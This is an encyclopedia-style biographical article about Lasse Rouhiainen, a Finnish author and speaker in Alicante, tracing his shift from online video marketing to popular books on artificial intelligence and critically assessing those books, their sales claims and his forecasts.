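# Lasse Rouhiainen: Finnish author and speaker on technology and artificial intelligence in Spain

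## From online marketing to artificial intelligence

Lasse Rouhiainen is a Finnish author, trainer and speaker who works from Alicante, Spain. For about a decade he taught online marketing to small businesses, covering websites, social networks, online video and paid advertising. He then turned to artificial intelligence, and his best-known book, *Inteligencia artificial* (2018), explains the subject to general readers in Spanish. A successor, *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti*, came out in January 2026. By then his work also covered generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request.

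Alienta, an imprint of the Spanish publishing group Grupo Planeta, published both AI books. Rouhiainen self-published at least two of his marketing books through CreateSpace, a print-on-demand service. Those books are good evidence of what he taught and when, but not that an editor thought them worth printing. Most of what is in print about him is promotional biography from publishers, events or booking agencies that are selling his work, and it needs similar care.

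### Finland, Alicante and the first workshops

The copyright page of his 2018 book gives his full name as Lasse Petteri Rouhiainen. The show notes to *How Artificial Intelligence will Change the World with Lasse Rouhiainen*, a Data Futurology podcast interview from February 2020, describe him as Finnish in origin and based in Spain. The booking agency Thinking Heads lists Alicante as the city he travels from in its profile, *Lasse Rouhiainen*. Little else about his origins is on record, and neither of Planeta's two biographies of him mentions a school, degree or home town.

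No reliable source dates his move to Spain. The earliest dated evidence of him there is Robin Good's interview *Online Video Marketing* (15 January 2009). Good, a writer on new media, introduced Rouhiainen as a video marketing expert in Alicante who worked mostly with tourism businesses.

In an undated interview for Media Shower's *10,000 Hours in 10 Minutes*, Rouhiainen said he had started out twelve years earlier as a summer intern at a small online travel company. His job was to bring more visitors to the website, so he began to study search engine optimisation, which means getting a page to appear high in search results. The internship was probably in 2002 or 2003, because he also mentioned "the new iPhone 6", which Apple released in September 2014. He did not say which country it was in. In 2007 he began giving small online workshops for entrepreneurs on video and "Web 2.0", the name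 then used for sites whose users supply the content.

Rouhiainen's *Online Video Marketing* (2008), a list of five common mistakes, appeared on a blog for home businesses on 12 March 2008. A closing note gave him the promotional title "Web 2.0 Marketing Expert" and directed readers to his English-language site, powerfulvideomarketing.com. The date fits his account of the workshops, since it places him in online marketing within about a year of them.

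### What a small business was meant to learn

Rouhiainen taught in English and Spanish, for audiences in the United States and Spain. The fullest description of this work is in his Spanish guide to YouTube, *Guía de usuario YouTube* (2013), where he mentions a video marketing course in English, online talks for the American market, and talks with practical workshops around Spain. The first 25 pages of the file are a YouTube manual from the United Socialist Party of Venezuela, and his own text follows with separate page numbers. Nothing in the file shows that the party hired him. His text looks older than the September 2013 date on the cover, since he writes that he has used YouTube for "more than two years" but was already giving advice about it in March 2008.

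The Spanish course that Rouhiainen sold at marketingconvideo.com was a private website for registered members. Its 14 videos, each with written explanations and pictures, explained how to prepare a video so that people find it on YouTube and in Google's results. He promised that buyers did not need much experience. The guide works as a free sample of the course. It shows beginners how to open an account, choose a channel's colours and upload a video. Businesses care most about how to get more views, but on this the guide gives only brief advice about keywords, taking part in the YouTube community and showing the videos on a blog, and refers readers to the paid course for the rest. As part of the same sales pitch, Rouhiainen says that hundreds of people had already used his methods successfully, but he names none of them.

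Rouhiainen advised businesses to pick one segment of the market, give it useful information, and end the video with a "call to action", a request that the viewer do something next, such as visit a website. In the 2008 article he warned against treating online video as another form of advertising. He recommended clips of under 50 seconds that open with a compelling ten-second introduction, and told readers to expect slower results than from paid advertisements.

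At Good's prompting, Rouhiainen explained how viewers find a video, using the invented example of a book about growing tropical flowers. The book's author would type the main phrase into Google's free keyword tool to see which variants people search for. A long, specific variant goes into the video's title, where it has a better chance of matching a search, and the others become subjects for further videos. Rouhiainen said that his seminars dealt mostly with finding topics and deciding what to say, and hardly at all with file formats, because his clients' main obstacle was producing videos in the first place. He pushed clients who had made three or five videos to make 10, 20 or 50, since in his experience only larger numbers brought results. Asked about software that automatically subscribes to other people's channels in the hope that they will subscribe back, he said that it worked for some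 marketers but that he had not used it and preferred to make contacts by hand.

By the time he spoke to Media Shower, he had widened this into a four-step plan for social media in general: research the ideal client and the competition, produce content, interact with the people who respond, and measure the outcome. To illustrate measurement, he described a restaurant that offers a free dessert through a Facebook coupon and counts how many customers redeem it. He said larger firms should know their cost per lead (what they pay to reach one potential customer), their conversion rate (the share of potential customers who buy) and the total cost of acquiring a customer. He listed eight places where he had given seminars, including the United States, Bahrain, Colombia and Lithuania.

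It is unknown whether clients earned more as a result. According to the biography printed with the Spanish edition of *Smart Social Media*, Rouhiainen has helped hundreds of small and medium-sized businesses and entrepreneurs from more than 30 countries, and has turned 200 people into successful social media consultants. The biography gives no names and does not define success, so these figures are only promotional claims.

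### The marketing books

Four marketing titles can be identified, two of which are the English and Spanish versions of the Facebook guide.

| Title | Language | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smart Social Media* | English and Spanish | English edition out by the time of the Media Shower interview, about 2014–15; Spanish edition undated | Not established |
| *101 Video Marketing Tips and Strategies for Small Businesses* | English | 21 December 2013, "new updated version" | CreateSpace |
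| *101 Facebook Marketing Tips and Strategies for Small Businesses* | English | 1 February 2016 | CreateSpace |
| *101 consejos de Facebook Marketing para tu empresa* | Spanish | Out by November 2018 | Not established |

The order of the first two is uncertain. Self-publication is certain only for the English video and Facebook guides. A podcast biography on Podbean mentions several books "published on Amazon" in English and Spanish. This is consistent with the others being self-published too, but Amazon also sells books from other publishers. Media Shower called *Smart Social Media* and the video guide Amazon best-sellers but gave no sales figures, date or category.

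*Smart Social Media* is for people who want to earn a living by running other companies' social media, while the other books are for business owners. It covers finding clients, planning their campaigns and subcontracting work. The English subtitle describes it as a guide to becoming a "highly paid" social media manager.

Rouhiainen's *101 Facebook Marketing Tips and Strategies for Small Businesses* (2016) best shows how he wrote for small firms. It has 192 pages for 101 tips and a set of interviews and case studies, which leaves less than two pages per tip. His *101 Video Marketing Tips and Strategies for Small Businesses* (2013) is even shorter, at 116 pages. Tips this short can explain what to do and perhaps how, but leave little room for evidence that the advice works. The Facebook tips include adjusting the privacy settings of a personal profile, studying competitors' marketing, targeting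 advertisements at specific groups of users, and answering customers through Messenger. Six outside marketers supply the interviews and case studies. Claudia Araujo describes how WhatsApp helped her company expand abroad, and Rocco Alberto Baldassarre describes an Instagram advertising strategy that brought 343 sales in 30 days.

The sales description of the book is less careful than the advice Rouhiainen gave elsewhere. It reports the 343 sales without the price of the product or the cost of the advertisements, so a reader cannot work out the cost of acquiring a customer, which he had told companies they must know. It also promises access to "up to 3.79 billion users combined". That total adds the monthly users of Facebook (1.59 billion), WhatsApp (1 billion), Messenger (800 million) and Instagram (400 million). Many people use more than one of these services, so the total counts some people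 up to four times.

Counts of his books also depend on what one adds up. Planeta credited him with four in its 2018 press sheet for Rouhiainen's *Inteligencia artificial*, while Goodreads, a website where readers catalogue and review books, lists 16. The four are easy to find if each work counts once whatever its language: *Smart Social Media*, the video guide, the Facebook guide and a book on higher education. (The press sheet names only two of them, so this is a reconstruction.)

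Editions and translations are enough to explain the larger number, without supposing a dozen unknown books. *Smart Social Media* and the Facebook guide each exist in two languages. F4 Group, a second booking agency, says in *Lasse Rouhiainen* that the 2018 AI book exists in seven. Together with the video guide, the education book and the new 2026 book, that makes 14. The video guide must have had an earlier version, since the 2013 one is an update, and a Central American library catalogue has separate records, dated 2018 and 2020, for the English AI book, Rouhiainen's *Artificial intelligence* (2018). The earlier video guide and the second catalogue record bring the total to 16. The match may be luck, because the figure of seven languages comes from an agency and Goodreads may divide the editions differently.

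### The change of subject

Before Rouhiainen turned to AI, his marketing work already combined practical advice with predictions about new technology. His 2013 video guide includes tips on Google's computerised glasses and on filming from drones. He told Media Shower that wearable computers would disrupt many industries and that most communication would move to messaging applications such as WhatsApp.

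*The Future of Higher Education: How Emerging Technologies Will Change Education Forever* kept the first of these and dropped the marketing. Its date has to be inferred from ISBNs. The Data Futurology notes link to a paperback whose ISBN begins with 1539. The ISBN of the video guide of December 2013 begins with 1494, and that of the Facebook guide of February 2016 begins with 1530. If the education book came from the same service, it probably followed the Facebook guide by some months, which would place it between his last known marketing book in English and the AI book of 2018. The library catalogue lists no publisher for the English version of the AI book, which is weak evidence that he self-published when he started writing about AI, as he had when he started writing about marketing.

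The show notes for Rouhiainen's February 2020 interview outline his account of the change in timed headings. He begins with how he started in "the world of data" and within two minutes turns to why there is so little information about AI. He discusses what inspired the education book after 18 minutes and the making of the AI book three minutes later. The headings do not include a motive, but the early question suggests he may have seen the lack of information as an opportunity. He had made a similar argument years before in his YouTube guide, where he urged Spanish speakers to start at once because their market was newer than the English one and had less competition. The same reasoning would have applied to a plain introduction to AI in Spanish in 2018. This is an interpretation of his career, and he is not on record as saying it.

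Rouhiainen moved away from marketing gradually. In 2018 Planeta introduced him as an expert in new technologies, video marketing, digital marketing and artificial intelligence, in that order. Mediterranean Observer's *Effective Video Marketing Growth Strategies for Tourism Businesses!* billed him as a best-selling author on AI, but it advertised a webinar in which he would teach hotels and travel companies about video, much as he had in 2009. The webinar was set for Monday 10 May, which fits 2021. F4 Group offers a seminar on generative AI in a profile that also describes him as travelling the world to explain social media marketing.

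The newer biography in Planeta's revised press sheet for Rouhiainen's *Inteligencia artificial* no longer mentions his marketing work or the count of four books, and calls him "one of the pioneers in AI since 2018". This is wrong as a description of the field, since researchers had been working on AI for some sixty years by then. It is fair only if it means that he was early in explaining AI to Spanish businesses, and even then 2018 is just the year of his own book. The number of countries where he has spoken has also changed from "more than 16" to "more than 15", a small sign that such texts handle figures loosely.

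Rouhiainen kept much of his approach as a marketing trainer when he wrote about AI. He reused the 101-item format of his work on video and Facebook in his 2018 AI book and again in the 101 strategies of 2026. He also continued to write for readers without technical training. According to its cover, the 2018 book contains no detailed technical explanations. The four people who recommend it there include an expert in personal branding and the author of a book on turning website visits into sales, and the Twitter name on the cover is still @lasseweb20.

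In his marketing guides, Rouhiainen promised tips that business owners could use immediately. His 2018 book puts less emphasis on immediate action. In it, he aims to arouse curiosity, lists further reading, and invites readers to consider how computer vision or speech recognition might help them in their jobs. The earlier emphasis returns with the 2026 book, *Domina la inteligencia artificial*, which the publisher describes as a book for applying, not for reading.

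## The books on artificial intelligence

Rouhiainen has written four books on artificial intelligence since 2018. He self-published the first in English, and Alienta published a Spanish edition ten months later. The second, for managers, came from Anaya Multimedia, a Spanish publisher of computing books. He self-published the third, on ChatGPT, and Alienta published the fourth.

| Title | Language | Date | Publisher |
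|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence: 101 Things You Must Know Today About Our Future* | English | 29 January 2018 | CreateSpace (self-published) |
| *Inteligencia artificial: 101 cosas que debes saber hoy sobre nuestro futuro* | Spanish | 20 November 2018 | Alienta |
| *Yapay Zekâ* (the same book) | Turkish | 1 June 2020 | Not established |
| *Inteligencia artificial para los negocios: 21 casos prácticos y opiniones de expertos* | Spanish | 2021 | Anaya Multimedia |
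| *ChatGPT: 101 Things You Must Know Today About ChatGPT and Generative AI* | English | 1 July 2024 | Self-published |
| *Domina la inteligencia artificial antes de que ella te domine a ti* | Spanish | 28 January 2026 | Alienta |

### The first book in English and Spanish

The Central American library catalogue leaves unclear who published Rouhiainen's English edition, but the Finnish online bookshop Booky lists CreateSpace as the publisher. The catalogue entry for the book credits Cindy Estra as editor. The copyright notices on the audiobook name Rouhiainen as the owner of both the text and the sound recording.

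According to its sales description, Rouhiainen's English edition answers 101 questions and includes more than 85 "visual presentations". The description lists managers, marketers, consultants, teachers, students and "everyone else who is interested in our future" among the intended readers, none of whom need previous knowledge of the subject.

Alienta's Spanish edition, priced at €14.95, keeps the English edition's ten chapters in the same order. The first introduces AI, the next seven cover industries, business processes, chatbots, the job market, driverless cars, robots and the big technology companies, and the last two answer frequently asked questions. Three chapter titles change from the present tense to the future. "How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing the Job Market", for example, becomes how it *will* change it. At 352 pages, the Spanish edition is about 50 pages longer than the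 English one, although page size and typesetting could explain the difference.

Some of the text is certainly new. Four of the 18 footnotes in the first 18 pages of chapter 1 cite articles from June 2018, five months after the English edition came out. These four support passages on a Google system that adds colour to black-and-white film, research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) into seeing through walls with radio waves, and the victory of OpenAI's software over human teams at the video game Dota 2. Three of the 18 footnotes cite Spanish-language technology sites, and the other 15 still cite sources in English.

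The copyright page of Rouhiainen's Spanish edition lists neither a translator nor an original title, and Planeta's press sheet does not mention the English version. A buyer in Spain could easily have taken the book for a new work. It is unknown whether Rouhiainen wrote the Spanish text himself.

### How the 2018 book works

Each of the 101 items is a question with a short answer. The first four cover what AI is, whether it will be able to see, hear and understand, whether data are "the new oil", and how fast the technology is developing. Rouhiainen usually starts with a definition, adds examples from recent news and ends with a remark about the future. He answers the first question with the definition he uses in his seminars, that AI is the ability of computers to do things that normally require human intelligence. He then gives a longer definition, in which machines use algorithms, learn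 from data and apply what they have learned when making decisions.

The chapter on the big technology companies is the longest, at 48 pages, followed by the one on the job market at 44. Chatbots get 34 pages and business processes only 22. These proportions make the book more useful to a reader who wants to follow AI news than to one who has to choose a system for a company.

Rouhiainen says he will mostly write "artificial intelligence" even where he technically means machine learning (programs that find patterns in data) or deep learning (machine learning with layered neural networks). This makes the book easier to read, but a reader of a passage on driverless cars, for example, may not know which technique the example depends on, or whether progress in one area is a reason to expect progress in another.

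His sources are mostly journalism. Of the 18 footnotes, 11 cite news and technology sites such as *Time*, CNBC and Quartz. Two cite YouTube videos, two cite Wikipedia, and the other three cite a statistics portal, a data science website and Facebook's engineering blog. None cites a research paper or a book. He attributes to the investment bank Merrill Lynch the figure that 80 to 90 per cent of business data are unstructured, but he took it from a Wikipedia article.

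News articles can be adequate sources for a popular book, but Rouhiainen did not always check them closely. He lists five occasions on which computers beat people at games, and three of the five have problems:

- He dates Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to 1996. The IBM computer won one game that year but lost the match, and won the rematch in 1997.
- For the defeat of the world's best Go player in 2016, he cites a *Time* article of 27 January, which appeared before the famous match against Lee Sedol in March.
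- He cites the same article for AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in October 2017.

### Sorting 10,000 photographs

Rouhiainen explains machine learning by asking the reader to imagine 10,000 photographs and an algorithm that has to find the ones with a cat in them. In supervised learning, people first show the algorithm photographs they have labelled as containing a cat, and it then identifies similar images. In unsupervised learning, it gets no labels and has to work out the categories itself. For reinforcement learning, the third type, he compares the algorithm to a dog that gets a reward for learning to sit.

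The task is the same in the first two cases, so the reader can see that the difference lies in the labels. The example also shows that supervised learning needs human work, because somebody has to sort a good number of photographs before the algorithm can sort the rest. This is probably the most important thing for a beginner to learn about the distinction, and Rouhiainen explains it in about a page without mathematics.

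His account of unsupervised learning is less accurate. He writes that the algorithm would have to put all the cat photographs into one category, but an algorithm without labels isn't given "cat" as a category. It groups similar images, and the similarity might be a dark background, a green lawn or the colour of the fur. A person would still have to inspect the groups and decide whether one of them means "cat", so his statement that the method needs no human intervention is too strong.

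He also leaves out that a supervised algorithm normally needs labelled photographs *without* cats, so that it can learn what is not a cat. The dog comparison conveys the idea of reward, but not that a program may have to make a long series of choices before it gets any feedback. AlphaGo Zero would have been a better example, because it learned by playing against itself, with a win or a loss as feedback at the end of each game. Rouhiainen describes that program ten pages later without connecting it to reinforcement learning.

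### From general introduction to manual

*Inteligencia artificial para los negocios* addresses a narrower audience. getAbstract, a company that sells summaries of business books, dates it to 2021 and recommends it to managers and business owners who want their organisations to benefit from AI. The bookseller Casa del Libro describes it as a book about companies during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, with contributions from 21 experts. The book also compares the national AI strategies of Spain and Finland.

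The book on ChatGPT was published in July 2024 as the second volume of a series that began with the 2018 book. All its known editions are in English. According to *CHATGPT* (2024), a listing on NetGalley, a website that gives reviewers free advance copies, the book has more than 25 ready-made prompts (instructions to type into the chatbot) and over 50 links to other tools. Like the 2018 book, it has 101 items in ten chapters and begins with an introduction, followed by industries and business processes. It then becomes a manual, with chapters on writing prompts, making images with DALL·E 3 and analysing data.

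A manual of this kind goes out of date faster than a general introduction. The audiobook description for Rouhiainen's *ChatGPT* lists ChatGPT Canvas and the o1 models among its topics. OpenAI released both in the autumn of 2024, so he must have revised the text within months. Self-publishing made this easy because he did not have to wait for a publisher to sell its existing copies.

Rouhiainen's 2026 book, *Domina la inteligencia artificial*, applies his practical approach to working life as a whole. According to Planeta's press sheet, it offers 101 strategies, whereas his 2018 book was organized around 101 questions. Its subjects include managing AI agents as if they were colleagues, contracts that pay for results instead of hours, and AI as a health adviser and teacher. The new book is for people who already live with AI, while the 2018 book looked three to ten years ahead.

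The publishers' sales texts make the two books sound more alike than this. Alienta sold the first as a guide to being on the winning side when technology transforms the world, and the second as the difference between leading the change and being replaced. The sales text for the 2018 English edition had already advertised strategies that readers could "quickly apply". It is hard to judge how well the 2026 book matches its sales text, because the press sheet describes the strategies only by theme and does not work through any of them.

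### What readers thought

The 2018 book has an average rating of 3.92 out of 5 on Goodreads, from 319 ratings, and 44 written reviews, according to the site's *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* page. In another count, of 314 ratings, 68 per cent of readers gave four or five stars and 9 per cent gave one or two. The record for the Turkish edition, *Yapay Zeka*, shows the same distribution. Goodreads evidently pools the ratings of all editions, so these figures do not isolate the Spanish edition's ratings.

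Admirers and critics mostly agree that the book is basic. One reader, Cav, found it easy to digest but "pretty standard fare", with little for anyone who already followed the subject. Manuel Domínguez Álvarez, who reviewed it in Spanish a month after Alienta published it, called it fairly superficial but suitable for a complete beginner, and compared it to a guide to what the internet contained on a particular date. Karla Covarrubias, who gave it five stars in 2023, responded to such criticism by saying that of course the book is basic, as is clear from its title.

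LadyR, the harshest of the Goodreads critics, complained in 2021 of second-hand information, repetitive chapter introductions and footnotes that were "misplaced and incorrect". The book's reliance on Wikipedia and YouTube and the errors in its list of games support at least part of this complaint. The book has also become dated. In June 2023 a reader reported many broken links and wanted it updated for that year's changes.

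The later books have had less attention. getAbstract gives *Inteligencia artificial para los negocios* an editorial rating of 9 out of 10 and praises its breadth and concrete examples, though the company has a commercial interest in recommending the books it summarises.

All ten reviews of the ChatGPT book in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* are positive, but the reviewers had free copies. Two warned that the contents would soon be out of date, and one of them said the book would be "old news" in 2026. The most detailed first-hand account is *101 Things You Must Know Today About ChatGPT and Generative AI* (mcmaenza, 2024), a blog post by a librarian who used to work in software. The librarian liked the plain language and found the answers about prompting useful even outside business. But the post repeats, almost word for word, a line from the sales description about revolutionising every industry,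 so it is not wholly independent of the publicity.

Too few library holdings are on record to measure demand for the books. The 2018 book is in the Central American university catalogue, and the library of Malaysia's Institute of Diplomacy and Foreign Relations has a copy of Rouhiainen's *ChatGPT*.

### "Bestseller" and "seven languages"

Planeta's current biography of Rouhiainen and NetGalley's listing both call the 2018 book a bestseller. F4 Group says it was a bestseller on Amazon, and the booking agency A-Speakers credits him with "multiple bestselling books". All four are selling his books or talks, and none gives a sales figure, a chart position or a date.

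An author's note that a French bookseller prints with the English edition credits Rouhiainen with "four best-selling books". If these are the four earlier titles that Planeta counted in 2018, the "best-selling" label may predate the AI book's success.

Amazon's data are inconclusive. A reseller's undated copy of the page for Rouhiainen's English edition shows 363 customer reviews averaging 4.4 out of 5, which is a real readership for a self-published book. It also shows a sales rank of about 843,000 among all books and 231st in robotics. Amazon's ranks reflect recent sales, so a low rank years after publication does not rule out a high one in 2018. A book can also top a small category for a day with modest sales. Alienta published Rouhiainen again, which is better evidence that the Spanish edition sold acceptably but does not prove it was a bestseller.

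The claim of translations into seven languages comes from three booking agencies, F4 Group, A-Speakers and The Closer, none of which names the languages. The Closer's biography is so close to F4 Group's that it adds no independent support. An earlier author's note, which the bookselling site AbeBooks prints with Rouhiainen's English edition, said only that translations into "several other languages" were under way.

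Editions exist in English, Spanish and Turkish. The other four may also exist, since small foreign publishers and self-published translations are easy to miss, but no title, publisher or date is available for any of them. A Goodreads review in Finnish doesn't prove that there is a Finnish edition, because the reviewer could have read the book in English.

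## What he says about AI and society

Rouhiainen has made much the same argument about AI since 2018. He argues that AI improves exponentially while people expect steady change, and that it will reach every sector. In his view, many jobs will disappear and others will be created, so millions of people will have to retrain, and people and firms should learn to use AI now. He makes the points about speed and reach himself in the opening chapter of the 2018 book, but the point about jobs comes mostly from the cover text, which Planeta and people recommending the book wrote.

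### Exponential progress

On page 32 Rouhiainen writes that AI learns exponentially, and that its achievements will be hard to imagine because people tend to think in a linear way. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each period, while linear growth adds the same amount. A quantity that starts at one passes 1,000 after ten years if it doubles every year, and reaches 11 if it gains one a year. Earlier in the chapter he also applies the word "exponential" to computers' processing power and to AI's "processes". He gives no growth rate for any of them.

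His most striking example is OpenAI's software for the video game Dota 2, which he says learned in one day what would take a human 180 years. He misreads the figure, because the software played the equivalent of 180 years of games against itself each day, and no human needs that much practice to play well. The figure measures how fast OpenAI's computers could run games and, if anything, suggests that the software learned less from each game than a person does.

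Teemu Roos, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, took the opposite view in an undated Primicias interview, *El número de empleos creados por innovaciones con Inteligencia Artificial será mayor*. He expected gradual improvement because tomorrow's problems would always be harder than today's. The evidence now favours Rouhiainen on speed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

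Whether the growth is exponential depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That growth is roughly linear, but the scale is arbitrary, so equal increases in score could represent larger and larger gains in what the systems can do. Rouhiainen's practical point, that people underestimate the pace, does not depend on the growth being exponential.

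### How far AI spreads, and who gains

Rouhiainen writes on page 17 that AI can be applied in almost every situation. His examples include tagging images, trading on financial markets, processing patients' data, predicting when machines will need repair and protecting banks from cyberattacks. These show that AI has uses in many industries, but not how soon firms will adopt them. He also says, without citing a source, that machines make significantly fewer errors than people doing the same tasks. That is true of some tasks, but a business owner who took it as a general rule might stop checking the results.

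Eight years later, AI use is widespread but uneven. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent.

Rouhiainen expects the gains from AI to be widely shared. He argues that data are better than oil because only a few companies profited from oil, whereas almost anyone can learn the basics of AI and find free data online. Three pages later he sets out a five-step scheme from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist, that favours the company that already has the most data. A company with more data makes better products, which attract more users. More users bring in more revenue, which pays for more AI experts, and their research makes the company stronger still. Rouhiainen presents both ideas with approval and does not discuss the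 tension between them. Under Lee's scheme a small firm can still use AI, but probably as a customer of the large ones.

### The forecasts for 2021 to 2028

In his 2018 book, Rouhiainen looked three to ten years ahead, and most of that period has now passed. His forecasts are hard to judge as right or wrong because the opening chapter gives no figures or specific dates for them.

He expected existing technologies to become much more powerful within ten years as more data became available, and gave autonomous vehicles as an example. These have improved, and Waymo, which Alphabet owns, sells rides in driverless cars in several US cities. Most people still drive themselves, however, and he doesn't say in the chapter how common he expected autonomous vehicles to be.

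Rouhiainen wrote that "in the near future" assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa would know more about their users than close friends or relatives do. This is half right at best. Many people now confide in chatbots, but newer products such as ChatGPT made this common, not Siri or Alexa. The forecast is also unclear about what "know" means. A company may hold years of somebody's messages and searches without its assistant understanding that person as a friend would. By 2026, Planeta's synopsis of Rouhiainen's new book described AIs as already knowing their users, listening to them and keeping them company. The synopsis also raises the question of what people lose when "the perfect relationship" is artificial, one of the few drawbacks it mentions.

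**Medical research.** After describing DeepMind's Go-playing program, he predicted that similar technologies would help researchers study and cure terminal diseases. Curing these diseases is much harder than helping to study them, but the prediction about research has held up well. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, became a standard tool in biology, and two of its developers received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

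In his own text, Rouhiainen writes that machines will take over tasks that people find difficult, boring or dangerous. Stronger claims appear on the covers. The English blurb includes a prediction that automation will replace many jobs but that there will also be "a huge number of new jobs", and the Spanish cover has a similar sentence. The claim that "millions" will need retraining comes from an endorsement by Jimmy Pons, not from Rouhiainen, though Pons may well be summarising the chapter on the job market fairly.

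Roos told Primicias that talk of massive job losses was somewhat exaggerated. He said early reports had put 50 per cent of jobs at risk, but the estimate had fallen to 10 per cent, and new jobs would outnumber the lost ones. He and Planeta therefore agree about the direction of change but disagree about how many people it will affect.

There is little sign of mass replacement so far. If AI had already replaced millions of workers, the economy would be producing the same output with far fewer people, and productivity would have jumped. The economist Jason Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of productivity gains from AI in the United States were "debatable and not large". This evidence covers only the present, and the forecast period has two years left. But "many jobs will go and many will appear" describes almost any decade of technological change, so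 readers would learn little if it came true.

### Why people should start now

On page 18 of his 2018 book, Rouhiainen writes that AI will give a competitive advantage to companies that try to understand and apply it quickly and effectively. getAbstract put it more strongly in its review of his 2021 business book, predicting that a gap would soon open between companies that use AI and those that do not.

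Planeta's synopsis of Rouhiainen's 2026 book is more urgent still. According to the synopsis, those who do not master the technology will fall behind, and every day without mastering it is a missed opportunity. AI is described as becoming invisible infrastructure, so the question is no longer whether people use it but where they do not. The synopsis also includes claims that humanoid robots watch a video, copy the task and improve at it, and that AI detects health problems before people do. The booking agency A-Speakers sells a talk by Rouhiainen on the same subject in the opposite tone, promising to move audiences "from fear to readiness" and to present AI as a catalyst, not a threat. Both messages encourage people to learn to use AI, which benefits Rouhiainen financially because he sells AI training.

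The figures for 2026 do not support this degree of urgency. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and only 16 per cent use it daily, so nearly half hardly use it at all. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before. Any gap between firms that use AI and those that do not is not yet visible in most firms' profits. These surveys do not measure the situation in Spain, where most of Rouhiainen's readers are.

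The evidence does not yet support the idea of AI agents as colleagues, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Surveys of use and profit, however, mostly reflect what firms did with earlier AI systems, and these systems have improved very quickly. Companies also need time to organise their data, retrain staff and change how they work, so a firm that waits for proof in its competitors' accounts may start too late. These are reasonable grounds for experimenting early, but they don't show that every day counts.

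Fast progress is also a problem for Rouhiainen's advice because it makes knowledge of particular tools go out of date sooner, as happened with his own book on ChatGPT. Later systems may also be easier to use, which would let latecomers catch up. Early learning is worth much more when it covers lasting skills, such as judging which tasks to delegate and how to check the results, than when it covers instructions for this year's product.

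### Data, bias and whom AI serves

The available sources mostly list Rouhiainen's ethical concerns without explaining his views on them. About seven minutes of his February 2020 interview with Data Futurology covered ethical problems, what people misunderstand about decision-making algorithms, where bias comes from, and how human-centred AI differs from consumer-centred AI. The show notes do not give his answers, but they link to MyData, an organisation that campaigns for people to control the data held about them. Podbean describes him as a supporter of the "Human Centered AI initiative".

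In his account of Lee's five steps, Rouhiainen describes data collection as a fair exchange, in which companies make services so useful that people willingly let them use their data. He gives Facebook as an example. The exchange is not fair if one person's consent gives a company access to hundreds of other people's data, as happened with Cambridge Analytica, the standard example of misused data. The political consultancy obtained information on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz that only about 270,000 people had taken. Most of the others were friends of the quiz takers and had not consented. The case became a scandal in March 2018, eight months before the Spanish edition of Rouhiainen's book came out.

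*El algoritmo y yo* (Anaya Multimedia), a book to which Rouhiainen contributed, gives an example of bias in a passage he did not write. Suppose an algorithm learns who needs psychological treatment from old records in which most patients are white. It may associate needing help with being white, and a health service that relied on it would then fail to offer treatment to black people, even if nobody intended this. Roos pointed to a different cause in his Primicias interview, saying that most AI specialists are young, privileged white men at powerful companies, who may not think of everyone their systems affect. Better records would help with the first problem, and a more varied workforce would help with the second.

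The contrast between human-centred and consumer-centred AI probably concerns whose interests a system serves. Usually, human-centred AI means AI that takes account of the wellbeing and rights of the people it affects, while consumer-centred AI treats them as customers. For instance, a video site's recommendations may keep viewers watching whether or not this is good for them. Anaya Multimedia explains that a recommendation algorithm adapts to each user but belongs to the company that provides it. The distinction fits awkwardly with Rouhiainen's business advice, which is mostly about gaining an advantage over competitors.

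### Personalised university teaching

Rouhiainen made a more specific proposal in *How AI and Data Could Personalize Higher Education*, published on Harvard Business Review's website in October 2019. He argued that universities teach everyone in the same way and that many students lose interest or drop out. AI could analyse data on each student's abilities and progress and show teachers which students need extra tutoring and which need harder work. Lecturers would still do the teaching. Planeta's biography describes his work as "recognised" by Harvard Business Review, but the known basis for this is that the magazine published an article he wrote.

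The proposal was early. Six years later, EDUCAUSE Review's *From Personalized to Precision Learning* (2025) argued that teaching of this kind needs AI, modern data systems and detailed learner profiles, and that universities had lacked all three until then. Its examples still involve imaginary students. Marcus sits down to study at ten in the evening, and the AI gives him a light revision game instead of intensive practice because his personal data show that he has slept badly. Kaya is working quickly and accurately, so she gets a harder task, a chart based on a garden dataset she uploaded the week before.

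Rouhiainen's worry about the misuse of data is much more pressing in Marcus's case, where the university has to know how he sleeps, than in Kaya's, which requires only her coursework. The more closely a system adapts to a student, the more it has to record about their life, and a student who depends on the university for a degree may find it hard to refuse.

### Control, catastrophe and regulation

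Rouhiainen's views on AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe are not established. The first four answers in his 2018 book do not mention these subjects or regulation, and the titles of its two closing question-and-answer chapters do not indicate what they cover. He does say that the growth of AI means people must watch for its possible disadvantages, but he does not name any. He also repeats AI expert Sebastian Thrun's suggestion to call the field "data science" because the name is less intimidating.

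Rouhiainen comes closest to discussing regulation when he writes about access to data. He reports that many experts have demanded that the large technology companies release some of their data for other firms to use. This would weaken the advantage that Lee's five steps give to the largest companies. Rouhiainen does not take a side, saying only that the idea raises considerable questions.

The subjects other people choose for him suggest that they see him as a specialist in work. In Anaya Multimedia's collection, his contribution is at most five pages long and appears in the part about AI as an ally at work. Other contributors included a constitutional lawyer, who wrote about the European Commission's proposed AI law, and a defence specialist, who contributed to the part on malicious use.

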